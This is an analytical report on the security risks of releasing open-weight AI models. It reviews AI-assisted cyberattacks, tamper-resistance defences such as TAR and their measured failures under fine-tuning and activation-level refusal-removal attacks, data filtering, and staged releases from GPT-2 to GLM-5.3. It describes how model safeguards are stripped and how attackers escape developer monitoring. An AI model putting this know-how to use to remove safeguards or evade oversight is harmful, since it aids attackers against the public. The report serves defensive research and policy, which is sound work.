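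Criminals and spies have used Claude in attacks. In 2025 Anthropic described a case of what it called "vibe hacking", and later the first large espionage campaign in which AI did most of the work. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that works for the US government, treats the campaign as a turning point. These cases count against any claim that closed models keep attackers out, because the attackers got a great deal of help from a model that was trained to refuse and monitored by its developer.

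The cases are public, though, because the attackers' instructions passed through Anthropic's service, which the company was monitoring. It could see what they were asking for, close the accounts and explain to defenders how the attacks had worked. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, the victims might have noticed the intrusion, but nobody outside the group could have read its conversations with the model.

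The security researcher Joshua Saxe makes this privacy central to the argument of *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. Saxe wrote that a private assistant that helps with many tasks could change the criminal economy by letting a few people manage teams of AI agents as they break into networks and spread through them. Most of that economy, in Saxe's view, does not depend on any single task that AI could newly make possible. Saxe thought a model at the level of GLM-5.2 was capable enough to be such an assistant. If that is right, waiting for open-weight models to match Mythos would have meant watching the wrong threshold, and removing refusals would matter less to criminals than being able to work unobserved.

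Running a large model is not completely private. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, which most attackers would have to rent. Rental companies have payment details and can respond to police requests, but they do not normally monitor what customers run. An attacker could also use stolen machines or hardware in a country that does not cooperate with the police.

Monitoring also has limits. Anthropic's published cases are the ones it caught, and nobody knows how many it missed. In those cases, detection came too late to prevent all the harm. It still lets a developer end an operation and warn other targets, which an open-weight developer cannot do.

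An attacker therefore faces a trade-off between the two kinds of model. A closed model is better at the work. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 performed at the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. An open-weight model offers privacy, and often a lower price. When Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that it cost roughly half as much to run as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Attackers who expect to be caught would value the privacy more, and they are probably also the most experienced.

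### Looking for actual harm

If open-weight models without refusals were already causing serious harm, we might expect to see cases by now. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that people had used altered open image generators to make sexual images of real people, causing documented harm. There is much less public evidence of harm from altered language models.

Booz Allen Hamilton lists three AI-run attacks between autumn 2025 and August 2026. Two involved closed models: an espionage campaign used Claude, and OpenAI's models carried out an intrusion at Hugging Face. In the third, suspected Chinese state actors reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country in mid-August, but Booz Allen Hamilton does not name the model. None of the three attacks is therefore confirmed to have used an open-weight model, with or without its refusals removed.

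Lambert thought that people who raised the alarm had made a testable prediction, and that the lack of visible change after GLM-5.3's release was evidence against it. In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin had said that it "would be an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos. Anthropic had warned that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe".

How much the lack of cases proves depends on how likely a case would be to come to light. Let *q* be the probability that, if serious misuse were happening, the public would have learned of it by now. If nobody would report such a case falsely, hearing nothing multiplies the odds of misuse by:

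1 − *q*

Silence multiplies the odds by 0.1 if *q* is 90%, but by 0.9 if *q* is 10%. In the second case, someone who was worried beforehand should be almost as worried afterwards.

For a disaster like the one Wiblin described, *q* is high. People would notice if hospitals, banks and power companies failed in large numbers, even if nobody could identify the model responsible. Lambert's observation is good evidence that no such disaster had happened by early October. For quieter crimes, such as data theft or the early stages of an extortion attack, *q* over a single month is low, because victims may discover or report a break-in late.

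Identifying the model is harder still. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the company could work out from its log what the intruder had done, but the public learned that the models were OpenAI's because OpenAI reported it. A victim's records show which machines an intruder reached and which commands it ran, but normally not which model wrote those commands. With an open-weight model, no developer can supply that information.

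The record is therefore biased towards closed models. Cases involving Claude come to light because Anthropic looks for them and publishes some of what it finds. The same number of attacks with GLM-5.3 would leave far fewer public traces. Two confirmed cases with closed models and none with open ones don't show that attackers prefer closed models, although they may well have done so in 2025, when open-weight models were weaker.

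The "Black October" disclosures do not fill the gap, because they partly reflect defenders' work. They included the PHP2Shell flaw and others in GitLab, which programmers use to store and manage code. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations with early access to Mythos found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

Reported hacks rose at around the same time, and at the end of October the cryptocurrency exchange Binance suffered a very large theft. Lambert did not think this was good evidence of a new kind of harm, because thieves have robbed cryptocurrency companies for years. He also treated reports that emergency security teams were under strain as a sign that the system was working. That is a generous reading, since the teams would also be under strain if the system were beginning to fail. He conceded that the disruption, so far confined to organisations that run large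 digital products, might spread.

Even if investigators confirmed that an attacker had used an open-weight model with its refusals removed, they would not know how much the removal had helped unless they knew whether the original model would have refused the same tasks. In the tests of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, the original models usually went ahead with hacking tasks, so an attacker may gain little by removing their refusals. A biological weapons case would be different, because at least some open-weight models refuse requests in that area, and rewording those requests does not easily get an answer.

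## Whether safeguards can survive in released weights

Someone who removes a model's refusals gains *a* × *r*, where *a* is the share of harmful tasks the model could complete and *r* is the share of requests it refuses. A developer that wants to publish the weights can try to reduce this gain by training the model's safeguards to withstand tampering, or by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model, which lowers *a*. Keeping knowledge out has done much better in tests so far, but it suits only some dangers, and most of the evidence comes from small models.

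A safeguard can be useful even if it can be broken. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make harmful changes burdensome. Researchers often measure that burden in fine-tuning steps. In each step, the model processes a small batch of examples and the training program slightly adjusts the weights.

### Training against a simulated attacker

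The best-known attempt at tamper resistance is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues presented in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), two months after Arditi and colleagues published their attack. Tamirisa and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the weights but only enough computing power for perhaps 500 steps of fine-tuning. They ignored attackers who could afford a large fraction of the original training cost, because such attackers could train their own model without safeguards.

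TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In the main experiments this was a form of unlearning, further training that makes a finished model behave as if it lacked certain knowledge. Unlearning alone offers little protection because fine-tuning soon brings the knowledge back, so TAR adds a second phase of training with two nested levels.

At the inner level, a simulated attacker takes the current weights, *θ*, and fine-tunes them on hazardous material for 64 steps. Each step moves the weights a small distance, *η*, in the direction that most reduces the attacker's error, *L*_harm:

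*θ* ← *θ* − *η* ∇*L*_harm(*θ*)

The result is an attacked model, attack(*θ*). At the outer level, the defender measures how dangerous the attacked model is and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. In the main experiments the defender did this 750 times, drawing each attack from a set *A*. The defender looks for the weights that minimise:

*λ*₁ × E[*L*_TR(attack(*θ*))] + *λ*₂ × *L*_retain(*θ*)

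Here E is the average over the attacks in *A*, and *L*_TR is low when the model is still safe after an attack. The last term, *L*_retain, preserves ordinary ability by rising if the model gets worse at predicting harmless text or if its activations on that text drift from their earlier values. Without this term, the defender could succeed by filling the model with noise, which would make it safe but useless. *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the balance between the two aims, and Tamirisa and colleagues used 4 and 1 for biology.

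Calculating exactly how a change in the starting weights would carry through all 64 steps would take too much computation. TAR approximates the effect by finding the adjustment that would make the attacked model safer and applying it to the weights the attack started from.

The choice of *L*_TR mattered a great deal. An earlier method tried to make the attacker's error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then fell again, so the attacker still succeeded. They got better results by training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word in a hazardous text.

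The test of TAR used a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on specialist knowledge that stands in for knowledge of weapons. Lower scores are safer, and guessing would score 25%. The table gives average scores after up to 26 different fine-tuning attacks.

| Field | No defence | Best earlier defence | TAR | General knowledge lost with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
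| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 12.6 points |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 11.7 points |
| Hacking | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 7.5 points |

These results were remarkable in 2024, since some researchers had thought the problem unsolvable. But the loss of general knowledge was large enough to put off most developers. Tamirisa and colleagues also reported that TAR gave uneven protection against some forms of fine-tuning that take less compute. A second version, which protected refusals instead of suppressing knowledge, was much less effective. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time with this version and 72.5% without it.

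### What other researchers found

By the end of 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues had re-examined TAR and a similar defence, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They used the published models and the original code, but ran each attack five times, with the training examples in a random order each time.

TAR's developers had reported results within the range of these runs. But the best run of each of the three attacks scored above 60% on the biology questions, close to the undefended model's score. An attacker can keep whichever run works, so a defence that usually holds is not secure.

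The safeguard in an earlier published version of the TAR model failed even without tampering. The model scored about 25% on the standard test, as if it knew nothing, but above 45% when the team asked the same questions in an ordinary chat format and read its full answers. The knowledge was still in the weights, but the standard test had missed it. The developers' next version did not have this flaw but responded badly to harmless biology questions.

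Qi and colleagues compare a sound claim about a defence to the rating on a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Claims that a model is "tamper-resistant" have often not specified which attacks it withstands or how much effort from an attacker.

Two more years of work on defences did not help much. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five with built-in defences. They tried 40 settings for each model and attack, and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a broad exam. Without that limit, the test would have counted some badly damaged models as dangerous. One answered harmful requests readily, but its exam score had dropped from 59% to 18%.

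Each answer to a harmful request received a score from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the most effective attack on each. TAR lowered that score from 0.88 to 0.76 for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. But the TAR model scored only about 18% on the exam before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most of it came from wrong answers.

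Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences into three models. Four left average harm within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two chat models. Two others nearly destroyed the Llama models' exam scores and still failed to stop the attacks. Preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion weights suggest that greater size doesn't help.

The defences did better against a much weaker attack, in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful and training stopped after 64 steps. This is closer to what happens when a company fine-tunes a model on data with a few bad examples. A defence called Booster, with its settings tuned for this attack, cut one model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Tamper-resistant training may therefore help careful users avoid weakening a model by accident, even if it does not stop deliberate tampering.

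Measuring a model only before and after an attack can also hide how long a defence lasted. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, tested 11 models every 100 steps during attacks of 500 steps. At each point, *t*, they multiplied safety, *S*(*t*), by general ability, *C*(*t*), and added up the products over the whole attack:

∫ *S*(*t*) × *C*(*t*) d*t*

A model scores well only if it is both safe and capable. TAR scored lowest, at 0.145, because its capability collapsed while its safety stayed high. An undefended Llama model of the same size scored 0.316. The best of the three defended models scored 0.321, but Dahlgren and Muhamed used only 100 questions per exam, so the 0.005 lead means little.

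### Attacks the defences were not built for

Most of this work tested defences against fine-tuning, the attack they were designed to resist. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked whether an attacker needs to fine-tune at all. They protected an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 with either TAR or SEAM, a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability, and then applied an activation-level attack. The table shows the share of harmful requests from three standard tests that each model answered before and after the attack.

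| Test | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM made the unaltered model more likely to refuse but gave almost no protection against the attack. TAR gave more protection, but it is unclear how much, because the study also reports a figure of 77% for TAR on HarmBench under what it describes as the same search. The study counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 variants of the attack succeeded, which overstates what one attempt would achieve. But a much smaller number of well-chosen variants accounted for most of the successes.

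The experiment used the version of TAR that protects refusals, which had performed weakly from the start, so it doesn't show how an activation-level attack would fare against the version that suppresses knowledge. But it does show that developers can't assume a model that withstands a resource-intensive attack will also withstand the attacks that require the fewest resources.

The formula for TAR explains why. Training lowers the average danger over *A*, the set of attacks that the defender simulates. An attacker can choose from a larger set, *B*, which contains every possible way of altering the model. If *H* is the harm that a model can do, the danger from releasing it depends on the worst case:

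max *H*(attack(*θ*)), over all attacks in *B*

A low average over *A* places no limit on this maximum. In TAR, *A* contained only fine-tuning attacks, and fairly short ones.

Obstacles that slow down fine-tuning may also not affect an activation-level attack, which suppresses the refusal signal directly. Fine-tuning changes the weights in many small steps, each of which depends on the last, so a defender can try to choose starting weights from which those steps make no useful progress for the attacker. Even against fine-tuning, TAR's protection seems to have come partly from disrupting the first few steps, and attacks that got past them recovered the knowledge.

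A defender can respond by also training the model against the new attack. Kuo and colleagues did this, and it reduced the success of the simple attacks by 10% to 20%. Casper and colleagues suggest that training against a wider range of attacks might produce resistance that generalises better, but they also think methods applied after the main training may have fundamental limits. Developers of defences often report that a model withstands thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but when other teams have attacked those models, the most that Casper and colleagues know of any model withstanding is several hundred steps.

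### Keeping the knowledge out

All these defences leave the model's knowledge largely in place and are meant to block access to it. Data filtering instead removes dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They listed terms that appear in texts on hazardous biology, and their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the main collection. A gentler version used a second, small model to decide which suspicious documents from the last stage of training to keep. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

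The researchers also had to fix the test, because a model that always picked the longest answer would score 46% on the standard set of biology questions. They dropped the questions that other models could answer without reading them, and they also ran a version that did not show the model the answers side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They found no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

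The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant scientific text. The filtered models remained substantially resistant, withstanding more than ten times as much tampering as models with the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles had no effect on the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading defence that scrambles a model's activations on harmful material.

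An activation-level attack can do little against this kind of safeguard, because it releases only knowledge that the model already has. In terms of the formula, suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and could complete 60% of the tasks. Removing its refusals gains an attacker 54 percentage points. If filtering had cut the tasks it could complete to 5%, the same attack would gain only 4.5 points. (These figures are invented.)

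O'Brien and colleagues tried a harsher attack than removing refusals, searching for changes to the activations that would make the filtered models answer the biology questions correctly. The attack failed when the models could not compare the answers, but it worked surprisingly well on ordinary multiple-choice questions. The researchers suspect that the changes led the models to exploit patterns in the test rather than uncovering hidden knowledge. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them more resistant to this attack.

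The models withstood a lot of tampering compared with other defences, but not much in absolute terms. Each fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, and anyone who can do that could probably continue for longer at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training material would be a greater obstacle than computing power. The text and test questions they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material would be harder to assemble than this fairly harmless substitute. But nobody has established how much effort an attacker would need to put into the material for the training to work.

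### Later work on filtering

Several later studies have tried to make missing knowledge harder to restore, or to leave it out with fewer drawbacks. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text and regularly interrupted the training with steps that pushed the model away from medical knowledge. For a model with 1 billion weights, an attacker would need over 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as they would if the developer had only filtered the text. Stronger suppression also made the models worse at predicting the text they were meant to learn, though this trade-off improved as the models grew.

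*Deep Ignorance* removed whole documents, including many harmless ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) examines filtering individual tokens within a document. It argues that a developer could restore the missing knowledge fairly efficiently, while an attacker would find this expensive. If so, a company could publish the weights of the filtered model and offer the fuller one to vetted scientists through a service it controls.

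Models trained on genes and proteins raise the same question. The developers of Evo 2 left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data, and those of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody had tested how well this safeguard withstands tampering in such models. It also cites evidence that filtering has a greater effect in larger language models, though that evidence only covers models with up to 1.8 billion weights.

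Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers found one form of data filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. Developers rarely say how much text they removed or how they chose it, which makes such failures hard to explain. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for narrow scientific topics. A model might infer a narrow topic from related material, and larger models might need more extensive filtering because they learn more from each example.

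Filtering also does little to change how a model tends to behave. Models trained on text without toxic content were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful answers than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering's effect depends on how much precise information a behaviour requires. Explaining a laboratory procedure requires specific facts that appear in relatively few documents, while writing abuse or agreeing to a harmful request requires almost no specific facts.

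### Documents, search and overlapping skills

A model can use a fact it never learned if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Circuit breaking was enough to prevent this, but no defence or combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

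How much this matters depends on where the information comes from. If an attacker can find the right paper with an ordinary search, the model only helps with reading it. That help may be considerable if the task requires finding and combining dozens of papers. Human experts search their field better than beginners, and Casper and colleagues expect that the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model would be a worse research assistant even with full internet access. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

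Hacking poses a different problem, because the knowledge needed to attack software is mostly the knowledge needed to write and repair it. A developer could remove tutorials on breaking into networks, but a model that understands how browsers handle memory would still have much of what it needs to exploit a browser flaw. Removing that understanding too would make the model much less useful to programmers and defenders. GLM-5.3 shows how hard it is to separate attack skills from programming skills, since Z.AI did not intend to improve the model's ability to build exploits as much as it did. Casper and colleagues treat filtering for skills like these as an open question.

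Making refusals tamper-resistant would not be enough, because recent open-weight models seldom refuse hacking tasks. A developer would first have to train the model to refuse them and then find a way to make those refusals hard to remove.

Biology is a better case for filtering. Much of the most dangerous knowledge is specialised, most users never need it, and a person who lacks it would have to find it outside the filtered model. Filtering would still mainly hold back people who don't know what to look for. An experienced virologist could supply the missing facts, though they would also gain less from the model. For abuse, fraud and other harms that take little expertise, neither approach offers much protection against a determined user.

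### What would justify relying on a safeguard

Two of the habits that Qi and colleagues criticised are easy to correct. Tests should report the attacker's best result over many attempts, not the average, and people other than the defence's inventors should run them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must include malicious fine-tuning. Later results suggest that it should also include activation-level attacks, access to documents and search, and combinations of these, because defences that survived one of them alone have failed against another or against two together.

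The tests also need a standard for success. Let *U*(*c*) be the most dangerous help that a skilled attacker can get from the released model after spending *c* on tampering, and let *V*(*c*) be the help that the same money would buy without that model. The safeguard is strong enough if, for every budget an attacker might realistically have,

*U*(*c*) ≤ *V*(*c*)

This requires only that breaking the safeguard give the attacker no advantage over other options, such as using a different model or hiring an expert. The safeguard does not have to last forever. *V* should be based on a fixed date rather than on the latest open model, to prevent a gradual rise in risk.

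The cost of removing a safeguard should be compared with the budget of the best-funded person who might publish an altered copy, because everyone else can download that copy. If restoring a model's dangerous knowledge cost $50,000, most individuals would be deterred, but the cost would be only about $3.20 per download for an altered model with the average number of downloads on Hugging Face.

No published result for a large model meets this standard. Tamper-resistant training clearly fails it, because attackers have needed only modest effort to recover most of what it was supposed to protect. Filtering comes closer in biology, but the main evidence comes from models with 6.9 billion weights that scored only about 50% on the original biology test even without filtering. None of them had been trained as chat assistants, and researchers tested their knowledge with multiple-choice questions,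 not practical tasks. A convincing test would use a filtered model near the frontier, have experts grade its help with realistic work, and compare it with an otherwise identical unfiltered model after the same tampering.

Until someone runs such a test, a developer has good reason to filter hazardous biology out of the training data for a model it intends to publish, because filtering takes few resources and appears to do little damage. But filtering does not yet justify publishing a model that would be too dangerous if it failed.

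## What staged release achieves

A developer that cannot rely on a model's built-in safeguards can still control when it releases the weights. In a staged release, it expands access in steps and uses the time between them to look for dangers or let other people prepare. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that the steps have no standard length and that serious research on a model's effects on society takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Some delays have led to much useful work, but developers have seldom said in advance what findings would lead them to withhold the weights.

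### Three practices with one name

"Staged release" can mean any of three practices, which developers often combine. A developer can publish a smaller model first and see what people do with it. It can give a few vetted users access to the full model so they can test it or use it to repair their own systems. Or it can offer the model to the public as a hosted service before publishing the weights.

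| Practice | What the delay makes possible | What ends when the developer publishes the full model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models first | Watching how people use and misuse a weaker version | The option of withholding the stronger version |
| Vetted users first | Outside testing, and repairs by defenders | Vetting, and the power to withdraw access |
| Hosted service first | Watching real use and improving the filters | Filters, monitoring and account bans |

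Repairs that defenders make before the weights are published remain in place afterward. The developer also keeps what it has learned, but it can no longer use that knowledge to decide against publication.

Offering a model as a hosted service first is a poor test of the risks of publishing its weights, because users never get the model without its refusals and filters. A developer might see little misuse for months and still not know what the model would do after an activation-level attack. Publishing a smaller model first gives useful results only if developers can predict the larger model's abilities from the smaller one's.

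### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, and published only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million weights. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company feared that people would use the larger versions to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI published the version with 355 million weights in May, the one with 774 million in August and the one with 1.5 billion in November.

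According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI at first withheld the full model and began calling the process a "staged release" in May. Some researchers saw it as a smart precaution and others as a publicity stunt.

GPT-2 was not trained to refuse requests, so OpenAI had to judge each version by what it could do, with help from four outside organisations. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. Because the last increase was so small, OpenAI became more willing to publish the largest version. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and concluded that extremists could do the same.

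OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, but considered it too inaccurate to use alone because it estimated that a working system would need at least 99.9%. Its staff watched public forums for misuse. They saw some talk of spam and phishing, mostly from people with little technical understanding, but no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that this monitoring would probably miss governments and sophisticated criminals.

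In August OpenAI said that a partner's research, or misuse of the 774-million-weight version, might change its plan to publish the largest version. But it did not say how much misuse would be too much, and the Middlebury finding did not change the plan. By November other organisations had released larger models, so holding back the last version would have protected people very little. OpenAI said it was completing the stages to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

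OpenAI's nine-month staged release of GPT-2 produced research that other developers could use, but OpenAI chose the researchers. Testers who depend on a developer's goodwill may fear losing their access if they report something unflattering. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access.

### Leaks from restricted access

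Restricted access can end before the developer intends. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of LLaMA, the first of its Llama language models, only to researchers it approved case by case. CyberScoop reported that somebody then posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and that copies spread quickly through file-sharing networks. In June, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company's vetting seemed to have been minimal and that the full model had appeared online within days (Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

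Meta had said that sharing its models would help researchers evaluate them. The leak left almost no time for them to do so, and no result could have stopped the release because someone else had already made the decision.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have the weights. If 100 researchers each had an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. Developers can avoid this risk by offering the model as a service, since users then never receive the weights. OpenAI gave some of its GPT-2 partners this kind of access to the larger models. But evaluators who use a service depend on the developer for any test that alters the model.

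### The delay of gpt-oss

OpenAI postponed its next open-weight language model twice in the summer of 2025. In June its chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the first delay to "something unexpected and quite amazing", not to safety, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*.

On 11 July, a week before the new release date, Altman announced another delay to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas". His reason, quoted by Gizmodo, was that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". OpenAI's Aidan Clark added, "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that the company could not retire the model later (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). Altman gave no new date, but OpenAI released both sizes of gpt-oss on 5 August (Goldman, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*,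 2025).

That month OpenAI also published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a study in which it trained copies of gpt-oss to be dangerous. Altman had not named the extra tests, so it is unclear how much of this work took place during the delay. But the study was the right kind of test for the release decision because it measured what an attacker could make of the weights. OpenAI could also compare the results with o3, whose risk it had already rated. Scores well above o3's could plausibly have stopped the release, although OpenAI ran the study and made the decision itself.

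### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Instead, it started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. The organisations included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Help Net Security, *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*). Anthropic was not planning to publish the weights, so this was a staged release of a closed model.

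Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports results up to 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws in its critical systems and rated 400 of them serious.

Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, were much slower. Anthropic used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Security specialists, nearly all from outside firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated as serious. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. Somebody then had to report each flaw to the software's maintainers, who had to write a patch. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of 97 patches (Openwall, 2026). Some maintainers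 asked the company to slow down.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move". He found it odd that so few flaws had been patched, and complained that Anthropic would not release the details. The Cloud Security Alliance calculated that developers had patched 6% of the flaws Anthropic had reported and less than 1% of all the flaws found.

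The lower figure is misleading. It appears to divide patches in open-source projects by a total made up largely of flaws that Glasswing's partners had found in their own software. Mozilla alone had fixed 271 flaws in its software. The 6% figure is sound, but it dates from less than seven weeks after the announcement, when many of the reports were recent.

Anthropic's condition for ending the delay was having safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. On 22 May it said that no company, itself included, had them. It released Fable 5, the version with safeguards, 18 days later. Anthropic alone judged when it had met the condition, but it could at least partly correct a mistake, because it could still take the model offline, as it did when the US government barred foreign users.

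### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

When Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening its safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that selected partners would get access first, and that the most sensitive hacking functions would be limited to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told them that, as far as Wagner knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

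Z.AI combined all three practices. Besides the vetted partners, paying users could use GLM-5.3 through Z.AI's hosted service while the weights were still private (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Z.AI also published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, shortly before the main model's, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). That left only a day or two to learn from how people used the smaller model's weights.

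Z.AI said that it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the trained refusals came with the weights. Axios reported that the company acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication.

Z.ai published the weights on the evening of 28 August, as planned. The Chinese technology site ITHome (2026) reports in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重* that the licence requires a security review only of organisations that have more than $10 billion in annual revenue and want to offer the model as a service. Nearly everyone who might misuse the model is therefore exempt. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 gives detailed scores for programming and hacking but no results from the two weeks of safety evaluation. Z.ai writes there that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected",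 so experience with an earlier or smaller model would have been an unreliable guide to what this one could do. The model card's page showed 410,074 downloads in a month.

Z.AI gave defenders some help by publishing a list of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. But the count doesn't show how many flaws were repaired, and the list was ready on the day the two-week delay began, so the delay did not produce it.

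It is doubtful that the evaluation could have stopped the release. Z.AI could have postponed publication if its partners had found something alarming, but it announced the timing before they finished and did not say what findings would justify a delay.

### How long defenders have

Defenders also gain time from the lag between closed and open developers. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated this lag by comparing the release dates of recent open-weight models and closed models with similar hacking ability. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the best closed models from February. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. Open models therefore trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of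 a closed model from February.

AISI describes this gap as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models. It probably overestimated the gap slightly, because it did not try to get the most out of the open models. The longer simulations were also few. AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match the large jump that Mythos had just made.

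In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 came close to doing so. Z.AI published its weights 143 days (just under five months) after Mythos was announced, which is within AISI's range. Fasano and colleagues describe that period as a head start for defenders. The head start was shorter for organisations that were not among Glasswing's first partners, including about 150 that joined later.

A simple calculation shows why the length of the delay matters. Suppose defenders fix half of the remaining known flaws every 30 days. The share still unrepaired after *t* days is:

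(1/2)^(*t*/30)

After 14 days about 72% of the flaws remain, and after 150 days about 3%. The table also shows a slower case, in which defenders need 180 days to fix half.

| Delay | Unrepaired if half are fixed every 30 days | Unrepaired if half are fixed every 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 72% | 95% |
| 60 days | 25% | 79% |
| 120 days | 6% | 63% |
| 150 days | 3% | 56% |
| 210 days | Under 1% | 45% |

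Both rates are invented, and the true rate varies greatly. Anthropic reported that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but this leaves out flaws that are still unpatched, so it appears faster than either invented rate. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Some equipment may go unpatched for years. In SecureWorld's *Alert: China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding*, one specialist singles out old security cameras, door controls and building systems, which owners rarely update and sometimes do not know they have.

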